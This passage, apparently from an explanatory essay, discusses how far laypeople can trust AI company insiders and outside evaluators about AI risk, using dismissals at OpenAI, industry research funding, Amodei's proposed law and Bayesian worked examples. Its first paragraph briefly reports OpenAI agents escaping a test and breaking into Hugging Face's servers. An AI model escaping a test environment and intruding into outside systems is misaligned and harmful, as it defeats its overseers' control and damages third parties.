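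The three researchers blamed their dismissals on OpenAI's corporate interests. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details from anything he shared. They also feared that the way OpenAI had described the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

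Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI dismissed the employees. Someone can do valuable safety work and still break a reasonable rule about confidential information, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly when the information embarrasses it. OpenAI could show what happened by letting an independent body read its investigation. Meanwhile, its remaining employees have to guess what they can safely tell an outside evaluator, and the cautious ones will probably say less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

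### Company money in universities

Many of the university researchers a layperson might turn to instead also have ties to the industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the funding of AI researchers on the computer science faculties of four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding was known had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry's funding of scientists, which helped cigarette makers look responsible and influence what researchers studied.

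Newer figures show that industry has become more important to AI research. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report that about 70% of people who earned AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. These figures cover jobs and authorship, not grants, so they don't update the Abdallas' count. But a professor whose students hope to work at Google has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even without a grant.

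The comparison with tobacco goes too far if it suggests that these researchers are hiding a known danger. Most company grants pay for technical work that takes no position on catastrophe, and accepting a grant doesn't make a researcher's views wrong. The grants are more likely to affect which subjects get studied. Researchers who worry about AI also have funders, including charities concerned about extinction, which pay for much of the work on that risk. Few experts have no financial interest on either side, so a layperson who listened only to them would exclude most of the field.

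### When warning pays

Insiders may play down danger to protect sales. An insider who expects to lose something by warning the public, as Kokotajlo did, is easier to believe. But a warning can also benefit the person who gives it, because telling investors that a product could transform the world, for good or ill, suggests that it works. The heads of AI companies have also predicted much faster progress than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

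A warning can also lead to rules that hurt competitors. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose a law for the companies building the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour.

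Sacks's charge has some merit. A risk assessment costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so Anthropic could afford it more easily than a newcomer could. But the waiting period would most hurt a company whose own models were speeding up its research, and METR had just found that Anthropic's were. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. That would be odd if the purpose were to hurt them, although all three companies might gain from keeping newcomers out. Sacks also has interests of his own as a venture capitalist.

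The August report is also hard to explain as marketing. If Anthropic exaggerated its progress whenever it could, it would have rounded 1.97 up to two. Instead it chose wording that made the acceleration sound smaller, a few weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown partly because of that acceleration. A company may want investors to think its models are improving quickly and regulators to think they are under control, so it can have reasons to both overstate and understate its progress in the same document.

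Even if Sacks were right about Amodei's motives, that wouldn't show that the danger was small, because a person can profit from a true warning. But a motive does affect how much the warning should change a listener's mind, and simple probability can show the size of that effect.

### How much to believe an insider

Suppose a layperson thinks that high risk and low risk are equally likely and asks an insider which it is. The insider knows a good deal but has a reason to be reassuring. If the risk is low, the insider says "low risk" with probability 0.9. If it is high, the insider still says "low risk" with probability 0.6. After hearing "low risk", the layperson's belief that the risk is low should be:

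0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

This is barely more than the 50% the layperson started with, because the insider would probably have said the same thing anyway. A warning is much stronger evidence. The insider says "high risk" with probability 0.4 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low, so the layperson's belief in high risk should rise to:

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%

Now suppose warnings also bring publicity or favourable rules, so the insider warns with probability 0.3 even when the risk is low. The table shows what the layperson should believe in each case.

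| What the insider says | Chance if risk is low | Chance if risk is high | Layperson's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low risk", when warnings don't pay | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% that risk is low |
| "High risk", when warnings don't pay | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80% that risk is high |
| "High risk", when warnings pay | 0.3 | 0.4 | 57% that risk is high |
| "Low risk", when warnings pay | 0.7 | 0.6 | 54% that risk is low |

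Once the insider gains from giving warnings, a layperson learns little from either answer. The insider knows as much as before, but the answers depend less on that knowledge. If an answer were equally likely whether or not the danger was real, a layperson would learn nothing from it, even if the insider knew the truth perfectly. An outsider who was right only 70% of the time, both when the danger was real and when it wasn't, would be more useful than this insider.

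By the same arithmetic, a company that dismisses critics can make its other employees' reassurances less convincing. Suppose the dismissals frighten employees into warning half as often, with probability 0.05 if the risk is low and 0.2 if it is high. A warning should still raise the layperson's belief in high risk to 80%, because the ratio between the two probabilities hasn't changed. But a reassurance should now raise belief in low risk only to 54%.

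The listener's starting estimate also matters, since somebody who begins by giving high risk a 5% chance should move only to about 17% after the most convincing warning in the table. All these probabilities are invented, and a real listener has to guess them from the insider's situation. The first two rows are probably closer for a junior engineer who could lose a job by speaking, while the last two may be closer for a chief executive who is asking for new laws while raising money.

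Insiders' interests also distort some of their statements more than others. An executive can call a risk "low" without much fear of contradiction, because "low" has no agreed meaning. Misstating a benchmark score is harder when other people can check it later. Laypeople should therefore give more weight to insiders' specific claims about what a model did than to their overall judgment of how dangerous it is.

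### What outside evaluators add

An outside evaluator can see much of what an insider sees without owning the shares. Suppose the insider has said "low risk", leaving the layperson at 60%, and an evaluator who would agree with probability 0.8 if the risk were low and 0.3 if it were high then agrees. The layperson's odds go from 1.5 to 1, to 4 to 1:

1.5 × (0.8 ÷ 0.3) = 4

That makes the layperson 80% confident that the risk is low, so they have learned far more from the evaluator than from the insider. But if the company could choose what the evaluator saw, so that the evaluator had a 60% chance of agreeing even when the risk was high, the layperson should be only 67% confident.

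So it matters whether a company limits what an evaluator can publish or what it can see. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, METR had already seen the evidence and could use it, though the public had to trust METR about what it meant. When Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable, neither METR nor the public got the evidence. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this before the check ended. The figure would have shown how much computing power the company devoted to safety, regardless of what its executives said.

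A right to block publication is worse than redaction, because readers might never learn that a critical review existed. Anthropic had that right over an October review of its report on misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue aims their developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. For the later assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could at least tell where something was missing.

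METR has interests too. Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment, but METR acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

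METR seems to have been willing to criticize Anthropic so far. It called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate and found that the August report had understated the acceleration, while agreeing both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. Those criticisms make its agreement more credible. A second reader would also help. Mowshowitz backs Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let people read the redacted evidence without the company's permission. They would probably need technical advisers to understand it, ideally ones who don't hope to work at Anthropic.

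This kind of access helps most with questions that people can answer from a company's records, such as how fast its models are improving or whether its safeguards worked in a test. Anthropic's private data can't show how governments would respond to a disaster, or whether people would keep control of systems much more capable than today's. On those questions, its employees have less of an advantage over outsiders, and even an honest insider with no shares would be giving an opinion.
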